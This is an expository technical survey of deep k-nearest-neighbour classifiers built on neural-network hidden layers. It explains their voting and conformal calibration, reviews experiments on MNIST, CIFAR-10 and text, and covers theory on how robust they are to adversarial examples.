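# Deep k-nearest-neighbour classifiers on the hidden layers of neural networks: robustness to adversarial examples and its change with depth

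## What is a nearest-neighbour classifier on hidden layers, and what is it meant to resist?

A deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input using a neural network's hidden layers instead of its final answer. It takes the values that the network computes part-way through, finds the training examples that produced the most similar values, and chooses a label by a vote among their known labels. Papernot and McDaniel proposed the method, DkNN for short, in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (March 2018). They hoped, among other things, that it would protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network mislabels them. Most direct tests of this protection date from 2018 to 2021 and use small images.

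### Layers, representations and votes

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. An image enters as a list of pixel intensities, the opening layer transforms that list into another list of numbers, the next layer transforms the result, and so on to the end. For a network of *l* layers,

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(f_{l-2}(\dots f_0(x)))$$

where each layer has its own weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The last layer is usually a softmax, which turns a score for each class into a number between 0 and 1 so that all of them sum to 1. The class with the largest number is the network's label.

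The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each one produces a vector of activations for a given input, called the input's representation at that layer. In an image network, the early representations mostly reflect shapes and colours, later ones reflect combinations of these, and the last ones come close to representing the class itself. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, the vectors from the early layers had tens of thousands of activations.

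Nearest-neighbour classification is much simpler. It has no training phase in the usual sense and just stores the training examples. To label a new input, it measures the distance to every stored example, picks the *k* closest and returns their most common label. For example, if *k* is 5 and the five closest images are labelled 3, 3, 8, 3 and 5, it returns 3. This works tolerably well even on raw pixels. On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, measured 95.74% accuracy for it, against 99.24% for a neural network. A kNN readout uses the same vote but compares a layer's representations instead of pixels.

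"Closest" can mean more than one thing. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the difference in each coordinate, add up, take the root. Cosine distance looks only at the direction in which two vectors point and ignores their length, so that (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical although the Euclidean distance between them is about 20. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine distance, while Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, used Euclidean distance by default. The gap between the two is smaller than it looks. Once every vector has length 1,

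$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

and both measures rank the neighbours in the same order. Sitawarin and Wagner rely on this equivalence when they write their attack on DkNN in Euclidean terms.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that a perturbation a person could hardly see could change the label of any correctly labelled image they tried. Random noise was far less effective. When they added noise to MNIST digits until the digits were barely readable, the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, whereas perturbations computed to cause errors, typically about one sixteenth the size of that noise, reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the field's best-known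 example, a picture of a panda that a network no longer recognises after a change of 0.007 per pixel, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Research on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

To call a perturbation small one needs a way to measure it, and two norms dominate the experiments. Write δ for the list of changes, one per pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of that list,

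$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may use. Under ℓ∞, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it, every pixel may change by up to the limit and there is no restriction on how many pixels do.

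Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5.6 could instead turn 31 pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

Wang and colleagues state their budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They use 80 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a scale of 0 to 1, these are about 0.31 and 0.03. MNIST gets the far larger budget because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits easily after changes of about that size.

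Standard accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly after an attack, and it means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. It is only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack could lower it, and the bound can be very loose. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner wrote three new attacks that succeeded on every image.

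Four attacks recur in the experiments on neighbour votes. All use the gradient of the network's loss, a measure of its error. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the error.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

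Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, describe the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of this sort and after each one clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises BIM by projecting the image back into the set of allowed perturbations after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would rarely do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated stronger examples might exist.

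The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of doing the most damage within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

where *g* falls to zero or below exactly when the label has changed, and a search finds a suitable constant *c*. In its basic setting the attack has no reason to go further once the label flips, so its examples tend to lie just across the network's decision boundary. A classifier whose boundary runs a little differently may well label them correctly.

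Adversarial training is the main defence to compare with. It trains the network on attacked inputs, made afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the allowed perturbation of image *x*, with true label *y*, that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a version with FGSM, which cut one MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

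### Transferred and direct attacks

A neighbour vote gives an attacker no useful gradient. A small change to one pixel almost always leaves the same *k* training examples closest, so the label doesn't change and the gradient is zero. It is therefore convenient to test a kNN readout with a transferred attack, which computes an adversarial example against the network's own output and then feeds it to the readout. A direct attack targets the vote itself, and the attacker knows the training set and which layers vote. Sitawarin and Wagner assume the attacker also knows the network's weights, the value of *k* and the distance measure. They reason that the training set plays the same role in a nearest-neighbour classifier as weights do in other models, so hiding it would be like hiding the model.

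A toy example shows how much the network and the nearest-neighbour readout can differ. The input is the point (0, 0), and its true label is 3. The network uses only the horizontal coordinate and outputs 8 whenever that coordinate exceeds 1. The training set has one point labelled 3, at (0, −1), and one labelled 8, at (2, 3), and the readout returns the label of the nearer point. The attacker may move the input by a distance of 2.

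An attack on the network's output pushes the input sideways to (2, 0), and the network now classifies it as an 8. The readout still classifies it as a 3, because the stored 3 is about 2.24 away and the stored 8 is 3 away. With the same budget, an attacker who looks at the training set can instead move the input up to (0, 2). The stored 8 is then about 2.24 away and the stored 3 is 3 away, so the readout classifies the input as an 8. The vote withstood the first attack only because that attack did not target it, and a tester who stopped there would have overestimated its robustness.

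Transferred attacks sometimes succeed. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small MNIST network and fed them to another of a different size, which mislabelled 20.3% of them. When they transferred examples in the opposite direction, the rate was 6.6%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also tested other kinds of classifier. A decision tree mislabelled 87.42% of the examples they had made for a logistic regression model, whereas deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers were comparatively resistant to examples made for other model types. This was an encouraging but weak sign for combining the two. Examples made for one nearest-neighbour classifier often failed to fool another, but Papernot and colleagues suggested that this might simply be because the classifier has no gradient. A missing gradient makes good attacks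 harder to construct, but it is little evidence of whether they exist.

Transferred attacks can overstate robustness even for ordinary networks. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 95% accuracy under transferred attacks and 89% under the strongest direct ones, while their CIFAR-10 network kept 64% and 46%. Direct attacks on these networks are routine because their gradients are usable. For a neighbour vote, someone first has to devise a direct attack, and until then only the overstated figure from transferred attacks is available.

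### What the 2018 proposal was for

Papernot and McDaniel wanted the search for neighbours in each layer to provide usable confidence estimates and explanations of individual predictions, as well as robustness.

Confidence was a problem because softmax outputs look like probabilities but are unreliable as such. Networks often assign a higher value to the wrong label of an adversarial example than to the right label of the original image. When a network splits its estimate evenly between two classes, one cannot tell from the split whether the input is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. DkNN bases its estimate on the training data by counting the neighbours that disagree with a prediction, and converts that count into a score called credibility.

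People can inspect the neighbours as explanations of the network's predictions. Papernot and McDaniel tried this on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a large image network labels "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the picture as evidence of racial bias in the network. At the last hidden layer, the ten closest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the original label, but did not claim that this disproved the bias.

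The case for robustness rests on an intuition about how a network processes an adversarial example. Suppose a network labels a slightly altered picture of a panda "school bus". At the input, the picture is still almost identical to the original, so its nearest neighbours should be pandas. By the output, its neighbours are school buses. The neighbours must therefore change class at some layer in between, and checking them layer by layer should reveal the change. To evade this check, an attacker would have to make the picture resemble training examples of the wrong class at every layer, including the early ones that respond to simple visual features. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to require changes large enough to alter what a person sees.

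The intuition is sound, but it doesn't establish at which layer an adversarial image's neighbours switch to the wrong class. If an attacker can cause the switch in the earliest layer the method examines, the votes from that layer on may all be wrong. Even unaltered images can start out with neighbours of the wrong class. By Sitawarin and Wagner's figures, a vote on raw pixels mislabels about 4% of unaltered MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues had raised a more basic concern in 2014. Computer vision researchers often used the distance between representations to measure how different two images look, but adversarial examples show that two images can look the same and still have representations that belong to different classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier on hidden layers has the same problem because it relies on those distances.

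One question is whether the classifier resists attacks designed to change the neighbour vote, since much of the protection reported in 2018 later failed against them. Another is which layers to use, because Wang and colleagues found that classifying from deeper layers is more accurate on ordinary images but less accurate on attacked ones.

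## How do the layers turn neighbours into a label?

DkNN changes how a trained network labels a new input, but not how the network is trained. At each layer, it finds the *k* training examples closest to the input, then picks the most common label among these neighbours across all layers. It counts the neighbours with a different label and compares that count with the counts for ordinary held-out images to score how well the training data support the choice. Several later papers use the vote without this comparison.

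### Storing and searching the representations

Papernot and McDaniel start from a network trained in any standard way. They run each training example through it once and store the representation from every layer, together with the example's label. Their MNIST network has three convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by a fully connected layer with ten units, one per digit. Based on the filter sizes they list, an image produces 12,544 activations in the first layer, 3,200 in the second, 128 in the third and 10 in the last. For 60,000 training images, that is about 950 million stored numbers, and the total grows with the size of the network and the training set.

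Comparing a new input with every stored vector in every layer would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors into the same bucket. For cosine distance, the simplest such hash draws a random plane through the origin and records which side of it a vector lies on. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction usually lie on the same side, and the results for a dozen planes together form the address of a bucket. The search looks in the input's bucket, repeats this with other sets of planes, and computes exact distances only to the training examples it finds. DkNN uses a more refined hash based on the same principle.

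This shortcut can miss a true neighbour. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text and searched with a k-d tree, which is slower but more accurate. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, also used an exact search, because they needed the neighbours' correct order and distances.

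For each layer λ, the search returns a list Ω_λ of *k* labels, which may include repeats. The method then ignores the distances, so the closest neighbour counts as much as the *k*-th. This makes layers easier to combine, because label counts can be added even when one layer has 12,544 activations and another has 10, whereas distances in those two layers are on different scales.

### From disagreement to p-values

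DkNN scores a candidate label *j* by counting the neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label. Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of input *x* with label *j*:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\right|$$

The count means little by itself. Four layers with *k* = 75 supply 300 neighbours, and if 40 of them contradict a label, that might be normal for the dataset or very unusual. To find out, DkNN needs a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples that took no part in training. It computes the nonconformity of each one with its true label and collects the results in a list *A*. The p-value of label *j* is then the share of this list that is at least as large as the new input's count:

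$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A : \alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

A low p-value means that few calibration examples had so many neighbours contradicting their true label. DkNN's outputs follow directly:

$$\text{prediction}=\arg\max_j\, p_j(x)$$

$$\text{credibility}=\max_j\, p_j(x)$$

$$\text{confidence}=1-\max_{j\neq\text{prediction}} p_j(x)$$

The scheme comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that adds measures of reliability to an existing classifier's output. Its original form retrains the classifier for every new input, which would take far too much computation for a neural network. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use the inductive form, which needs only the held-out calibration set.

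The framework guarantees that if an input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label will have a p-value of 0.1 or less in at most about one case in ten. An adversarial example doesn't come from that source, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A label's p-value is not the probability that the label is right, and the p-values of the different labels need not add up to 1.

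Papernot later co-wrote *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), which describes DkNN's uncertainty estimate as "not statistically well-founded". The paper also notes that earlier methods evaluate each class by assuming it is correct. DkNN makes this assumption because every score in its calibration list belongs to a true label.

### A worked vote

Take an invented example with three layers, *k* = 5 and two classes, cat and dog. The neighbours of a new image carry these labels:

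| Layer | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

Seven neighbours have labels other than "dog" and eight have labels other than "cat", so α(*x*, dog) = 7 and α(*x*, cat) = 8. Suppose ten calibration examples have the scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. One of these scores is at least 7, so "dog" has a p-value of 0.1. None is at least 8, so "cat" has a p-value of 0. DkNN predicts "dog" with a credibility of 0.1 and a confidence of 1.

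Dog wins because the third layer's neighbours are all labelled dog, while the first two layers have a mix of labels. The first two layers alone would give cat a win of 7 to 3, and cat would also win by 2 to 1 if each layer cast a single vote for its most common label. All layers have the same number of votes, but a layer that concentrates them on one class has more influence on the total than a layer that spreads them over several. Later layers are likely to have more influence in real networks too, because Papernot and McDaniel found that the 75 neighbours of an unaltered image carry fewer different labels in later layers than in earlier ones.

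A confidence of 1 beside a credibility of 0.1 looks contradictory, but the two numbers describe different labels. Credibility measures the support for the predicted label, and confidence measures how little support the runner-up has. Here dog has very little support and cat has none. In fact low credibility always brings high confidence with it, because the runner-up's p-value cannot exceed the winner's:

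$$\text{confidence}\;\ge\;1-\text{credibility}$$

Confidence will be high for most other inputs too. The runner-up label can have at most half the votes, so at least half of the neighbours have a different label. Its p-value is the share of calibration examples whose true label had at least that many neighbours with other labels, and for an accurate classifier this share is tiny. In the example, at least 8 of the 15 neighbours must differ from the runner-up, while the highest calibration score is 7, so the confidence is 1 for any image. An image with cat votes of 5, 5 and 4 would also have a confidence of 1, but its credibility would be 0.7. Papernot and McDaniel likewise measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs. They concentrated their evaluation on credibility, which they also proposed using to detect adversarial examples.

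### Voting without p-values

If only the label matters, there is a shorter route. Wang and colleagues write DkNN's prediction as

$$y=\arg\max_c\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{K_c^l}{K}$$

where *K* is the number of neighbours per layer, elsewhere written *k*, and $K_c^l$ is the number of them in layer *l* that belong to class *c*. The set $\mathcal{L}$ contains the layers that someone has selected to vote. In the example, cat scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.4 and dog scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.6. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, use the same rule with every layer voting.

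Given the same neighbours, the summed vote and the p-values almost always pick the same class. Every neighbour either supports a label or contradicts it, so

$$\alpha(x,c)=K\,|\mathcal{L}|-\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}K_c^l$$

and the class with the most votes is also the class with the fewest contradictions. A class with fewer contradictions cannot have a lower p-value, though it can have an equal one. This happens when no calibration score is high enough to count for one class and too low to count for the other. If the calibration score of 7 in the example were a 3, both cat and dog would have a p-value of 0. The summed vote would still return "dog", whereas the p-value rule would need some way to break the tie. Papernot and McDaniel say that such ties are uncommon in practice. They seem most likely on inputs with so little support that every label lies beyond the whole calibration list. If the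 number of votes breaks the tie, the two rules are identical.

The documentation for the software implementation scio's *DkNN* also describes the standard method as equivalent to counting the neighbours' classes. An option in the software removes this equivalence by comparing each candidate label's score only with those of calibration examples of that class. Suppose that the dogs in the calibration set have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 neighbours of other classes, and the cats have 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9. If 7 of a test input's neighbours are not dogs and 8 are not cats, "dog" has a p-value of 0 and "cat" has 0.4. The prediction becomes "cat", although "dog" has more votes, because cats in this calibration set often have many neighbours of other classes.

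Papers also define credibility differently. Papernot and McDaniel define it as the share of calibration examples whose true label received at most as many votes as the new image's predicted label. Li and colleagues count only those with strictly fewer votes. In the example with the original calibration list, the stricter definition lowers dog's credibility from 0.1 to 0, because the calibration example with a score of 7 ties with the new image. An image with no contradicting neighbours would have a credibility of 0.7 instead of 1. Ties are probably common on easy datasets. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of unaltered test images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1, whereas p-values without ties would put only about 10% there. The same credibility threshold may therefore mean different things in different papers.

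Wallace and colleagues skip the calibration set and report "conformity", the percentage of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. For the dog in the example, this is 8 out of 15, or 53%. They also say they store the network's own predictions for the training examples as labels, while Papernot and McDaniel store the true labels. This makes little difference as long as the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly.

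The simplest version uses only one layer, so the sum has a single term and the method is an ordinary kNN readout. The choice of layer can then change the label. In the cat-and-dog example, the first layer would give "cat" by 4 to 1 and the third would give "dog" by 5 to 0. Sitawarin and Wagner used the third convolutional layer of the MNIST network because they found that it gave a good balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. In a follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), they call this version single-layered Deep kNN and describe it as a search in the penultimate layer, which is the same layer in that network. They also tested a scheme by Dubey and colleagues that averages and joins the representations of several layers into one vector, compresses it and searches for neighbours only once.

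Dziedzic and colleagues instead use more information from each layer by keeping the distances that the original vote discards. In each layer, their method, p-DkNN, finds the *k* nearest examples, groups their distances by class and tests whether some class is closer on average than the others. If so, it compares the classes in pairs with t-tests, a standard way to compare two averages. It then combines the results across layers and returns a label only if the evidence for at least one class is statistically significant. Otherwise it abstains, which the original DkNN does only if someone adds a threshold on credibility.

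### Choosing the settings

Papernot and McDaniel chose *k* = 75 by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best. Most later experiments kept this value. Wallace and colleagues also used 75 and reported that their results on text did not depend much on the value. A large *k* makes the vote less sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled training examples, but it requires enough examples of every class. If a class has only 50 training examples, at least 25 of the 75 neighbours in each layer must come from other classes, however good the representation is. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so the problem doesn't arise there. In one comparison with other methods, *p-DkNN* instead uses the formula *k* = ⌈*n*^0.4⌉. If *n* is the number of stored examples, this gives 82 for the MNIST training set, which is close to 75.

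Several later papers replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance, but none compares the two on the same network, so it is hard to say how much the choice affects the vote.

Studies differ most in which layers they use. In 2018, all four layers of the MNIST network voted. The network for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, had one more fully connected layer, so five layers voted, with 375 neighbours per input in total. Wang and colleagues used only the second and third convolutional layers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used the third and fourth of the five convolutional blocks of VGG16, a larger network. Wallace and colleagues used nearly every layer for most of their text classifiers, but only the two fully connected layers at the end for a task that compares two sentences.

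The layers can also have different weights. In *p-DkNN*, the weights are based on earlier evidence that examples of different classes remain mixed together in every layer except the last. For small networks, with two to four convolutional layers, Dziedzic and colleagues found it best to put more weight on the last layer. For a 34-layer network, they put more weight on the last few layers. They tuned these weights on the training set, and the best weights under attack might be quite different.

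Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration examples for MNIST, 750 for SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers, and 850 for GTSRB because it has more classes. They took these examples from the test set and left them out of the evaluation. With 750 examples, the p-values move in steps of 1/750, or about 0.0013, compared with 0.1 in the cat-and-dog example. A larger set would give finer steps but leave fewer images for testing. GTSRB has 43 classes, so 850 examples is only about 20 per class, which would be few for the class-by-class comparison that scio offers.

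Calibration uses held-out examples because a training example would be its own nearest neighbour, and the network has already been trained to fit it. Calibration scores from training examples would therefore be too low, making ordinary new images look poorly supported by comparison. The scores also depend on *k* and the choice of layers, so changing either means recomputing them.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

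Replacing the softmax with neighbour votes reduces standard accuracy little, if at all. In the 2018 experiments, DkNN was slightly less accurate than the network alone on MNIST and slightly more accurate on SVHN and GTSRB. The table also lists later experiments, including one on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Experiment | Dataset | Bare network | One layer votes | Several layers vote |
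|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | MNIST | 99.2% | – | 99.1% |
| | SVHN | 90.6% | – | 90.9% |
| | GTSRB | 93.4% | – | 93.6% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | MNIST | 99.24% | – | 98.83% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | MNIST | 98.78% | 98.70% | – |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | 99.17% | 98.98% | 98.89% |
| | SVHN | 89.93% | 88.37% | 90.35% |
| | FashionMNIST | 91.22% | 89.87% | 90.28% |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST | 99.06% | – | 98.78% |
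| | CIFAR-10 | 92.24% | – | 91.78% |

Most of these differences are too small to matter much. Papernot and McDaniel set aside 750 of the MNIST test images, and the 0.1-point gap between DkNN and the network corresponds to about nine of the remaining 9,250. The re-implementations on MNIST all found a slightly larger loss, up to about 0.4 points. On SVHN, Li and colleagues confirmed the small gain from DkNN and found that the last convolutional layer alone did about two points worse than all the layers together. On MNIST, the single layer did marginally better. Pooling the layers may therefore help more on harder images, but three datasets are too few to settle that.

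The pattern also holds for text. Wallace and colleagues compared DkNN with softmax on five text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, using two kinds of network for each. The two methods' accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 points. On the task that compares two sentences, DkNN reached 81.0% and softmax 81.2%.

The vote and the softmax often agree on ordinary inputs because training pushes examples of the same class together in the later layers. The neighbours there therefore tend to have the label that the softmax chooses.

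## Why expect nearest neighbours to resist small perturbations?

Since the vote and the softmax mostly agree on ordinary inputs, any advantage of the vote has to appear on attacked ones. Geometry gives a reason to expect one: a small change to an input changes its distance to each training example only slightly, so a wrong-class example that was much farther away than the right-class ones cannot become nearer than they are. Several theorems make this precise for plain kNN, which searches among the inputs themselves. In a hidden layer, the argument also depends on how much a small change to the input changes the representation.

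### A guarantee for one neighbour

With *k* = 1 the guarantee takes a few lines. Let $f_l(x)$ be the representation of input *x* at layer *l*. Write $D_r(x)$ for its distance to the nearest right-class training example in that layer and $D_w(x)$ for its distance to the nearest wrong-class one. The margin is

$$m = D_w(x) - D_r(x)$$

and the label is correct when *m* is positive. Suppose that the map from input to layer stretches distances by at most a factor *L*:

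$$\|f_l(a)-f_l(b)\|_2 \le L\,\|a-b\|_2$$

An attacker now adds a perturbation δ. For every training example *z*,

$$\big|\,\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(z)\|_2-\|f_l(x)-f_l(z)\|_2\,\big| \;\le\; \|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The first step is the triangle inequality: if a point moves by some distance, its distance to any fixed point changes by no more than that. The second step applies the stretching limit to *x* + δ and *x*. In the worst case, the right-class neighbour recedes by the full amount while the wrong-class one approaches by the full amount:

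$$D_r(x+\delta)\le D_r(x)+L\|\delta\|_2, \qquad D_w(x+\delta)\ge D_w(x)-L\|\delta\|_2$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$D_w(x+\delta)-D_r(x+\delta)\;\ge\; m-2L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < *m*/(2*L*), so no smaller change can flip the label, whatever attack produced it.

For example, suppose the nearest right-class example is 4 away, the nearest wrong-class example is 7 away, and *L* = 2. The margin is 3, and the guarantee covers any change below 0.75. After a change of 0.7, the right-class example is at most 5.4 away and the wrong-class example is at least 5.6 away. With *L* = 20, the guarantee would cover only changes below 0.075.

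Sitawarin and Wagner proved the case *L* = 1, for networks trained to meet that limit, and found that the guaranteed distance shrank in later layers. They point out that the bound is exact only when the input lies on the line between its two competing neighbours. In the earlier toy example, with the input at (0, 0), the right-class point at (0, −1) and the wrong-class point at (2, 3), the margin is 2.61 and the guarantee is 1.30, while the shortest move that flips the label is 1.34.

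### What happens as the training set grows

The guarantee is useful only if margins are large. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) examines how kNN behaves as the training set grows. The analysis covers two classes, Euclidean distance and an attacker who knows the classifier and its training data.

Their robustness radius at *x* is the distance from *x* to the closest input that the classifier labels differently. A large radius doesn't mean that the label is right, since a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite radius everywhere. They therefore also define astuteness, the share of examples with a correct label and a robustness radius of at least *r*. This is essentially adversarial accuracy against a perfect attack limited to ℓ2 perturbations of size *r*.

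Their first theorem shows that for any fixed *k*, the robustness radius at *x* tends to zero as the training set grows. It assumes that inputs at *x* belong sometimes to one class and sometimes to the other, that the class probabilities vary smoothly around *x*, and that the data spread out continuously instead of piling up on single points. The proof uses many separate balls within a tiny region around *x*, each with enough training examples to supply its own *k* neighbours. With enough balls, some will by chance contain neighbours that all have one label, and others will contain neighbours that all have the other. An attacker can therefore change the label the classifier gives *x* by moving it a tiny distance.

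This happens even where accuracy is good. If one label has a 90% probability throughout a region, 1-NN still gets about 82% of new examples there right, but its robustness radius shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

How soon the problem appears depends heavily on *k*. In the same region, the less likely label wins a vote of five neighbours about 0.9% of the time. An attacker who can choose from around 350 independent balls therefore has a 95% chance of finding one where that label wins. With 75 neighbours, the probability that it wins a given vote is less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. The theorem still holds for *k* = 75, but the training set it describes is too large to exist in practice.

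Where labels are certain, the result reverses. If every point within *r* of *x* is surrounded by data of a single class, kNN with a fixed *k* has a robustness radius of at least *r* given enough training data. Clean images of digits are much closer to this case. But for 784 pixels and *k* = 1, the sample size that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove sufficient is more than 10<sup>14</sup> images. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

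Another way to deal with uncertain labels is to let *k* grow quickly with the number of training examples *n* and the number of input dimensions *d*, at a rate of at least

$$k \sim \sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

Then, with high probability, the share of each label among the *k* nearest neighbours is close to its true probability at every point, so an attacker cannot exploit places where the neighbours' labels are unrepresentative by chance. In the limit, kNN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. If that classifier is fragile, so is kNN. For MNIST, with *d* = 784 and *n* = 60,000, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours before any constant factor is applied, more than three times the number of training images of any digit. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call such values too high for practical use and leave the range between their two regimes as an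 open problem.

They instead propose to clean the training set and then use ordinary 1-NN. For each training example, the algorithm checks whether one label has a clear majority among a moderately large group of neighbours. It marks the example as safe if its own label matches that majority and every other training example within distance *r* has the same clear majority label. It then keeps the largest set that includes all the safe examples and has no two examples of different classes within *r* of each other.

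The theorem for this method gives a robustness radius of at least *r* − 2τ in dense regions with clear labels, where τ is the distance within which a test input has a safe training example. This bound looks twice as large as it should be. If two training examples of different classes are just over *r* apart, an input that starts at one and moves towards the other changes label about halfway, after a distance of about *r*/2. Separation ensures that the margin is at least *r* − 2τ, and the argument for one neighbour then shows that the robustness radius is at least half the margin, or *r*/2 − τ.

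In experiments, the cleaned 1-NN did better than the ordinary version on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on one that predicts the age of abalone from seven measurements. It also did better than versions whose training sets included attacked copies. On MNIST 1s and 7s, with 2,000 training images, it was slightly less accurate under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones. The method needs many examples relative to the number of dimensions, and image datasets rarely have enough.

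### The shape of Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that every point's label is certain and ask how densely the training examples must cover the data. They model each class as a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the much larger space of possible inputs. Most combinations of pixels look like noise, and images of a digit vary in only a limited number of ways, such as slant and thickness. An attacker may start anywhere on a class's surface and move off it by up to ε.

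A training example's Voronoi cell is the region of space closer to it than to any other training example. When examples lie densely along a surface, their cells are narrow along the surface and long perpendicular to it. Suppose one class lies along a line with an example every 0.1, and the other class lies along a parallel line 2 away. An input that starts on the first line and moves 0.9 straight towards the second is still closer to its own class, which is about 0.9 away, than to the other, which is at least 1.1 away.

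Attacks on networks tend to go in these perpendicular directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angles of FGSM perturbations in an artificial dataset of two concentric circles. Between 88% and 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, depending on how many extra dimensions surrounded the circles. Extra dimensions gave attackers more directions and made the networks easier to fool, but had almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier tested on the same attacked points.

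Their theorem turns this into a condition on the training set. Let *g* be the shortest distance from any class's surface to the boundary midway between classes, and suppose every point on a surface has a training example of its own class within distance *c*. A perturbed input is then at most ε + *c* from an example of its own class, while every other class is at least 2*g* − ε away. 1-NN is therefore correct for all perturbations up to ε if

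$$c \le 2(g-\varepsilon)$$

If the training examples lie up to τ off their surfaces, the limit on *c* drops by τ.

For comparison, they model adversarial training as a method that guarantees the right label only within a fixed distance of each training example. That requires *c* ≤ *g* − ε, half the spacing that 1-NN allows. In high dimensions, halving the spacing takes many more examples. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension 20, the idealised method needs at least 2<sup>10</sup> (about 1,000) times as many examples as 1-NN. But the model makes a worst-case assumption about a network's behaviour away from its training examples, and real networks may generalise better.

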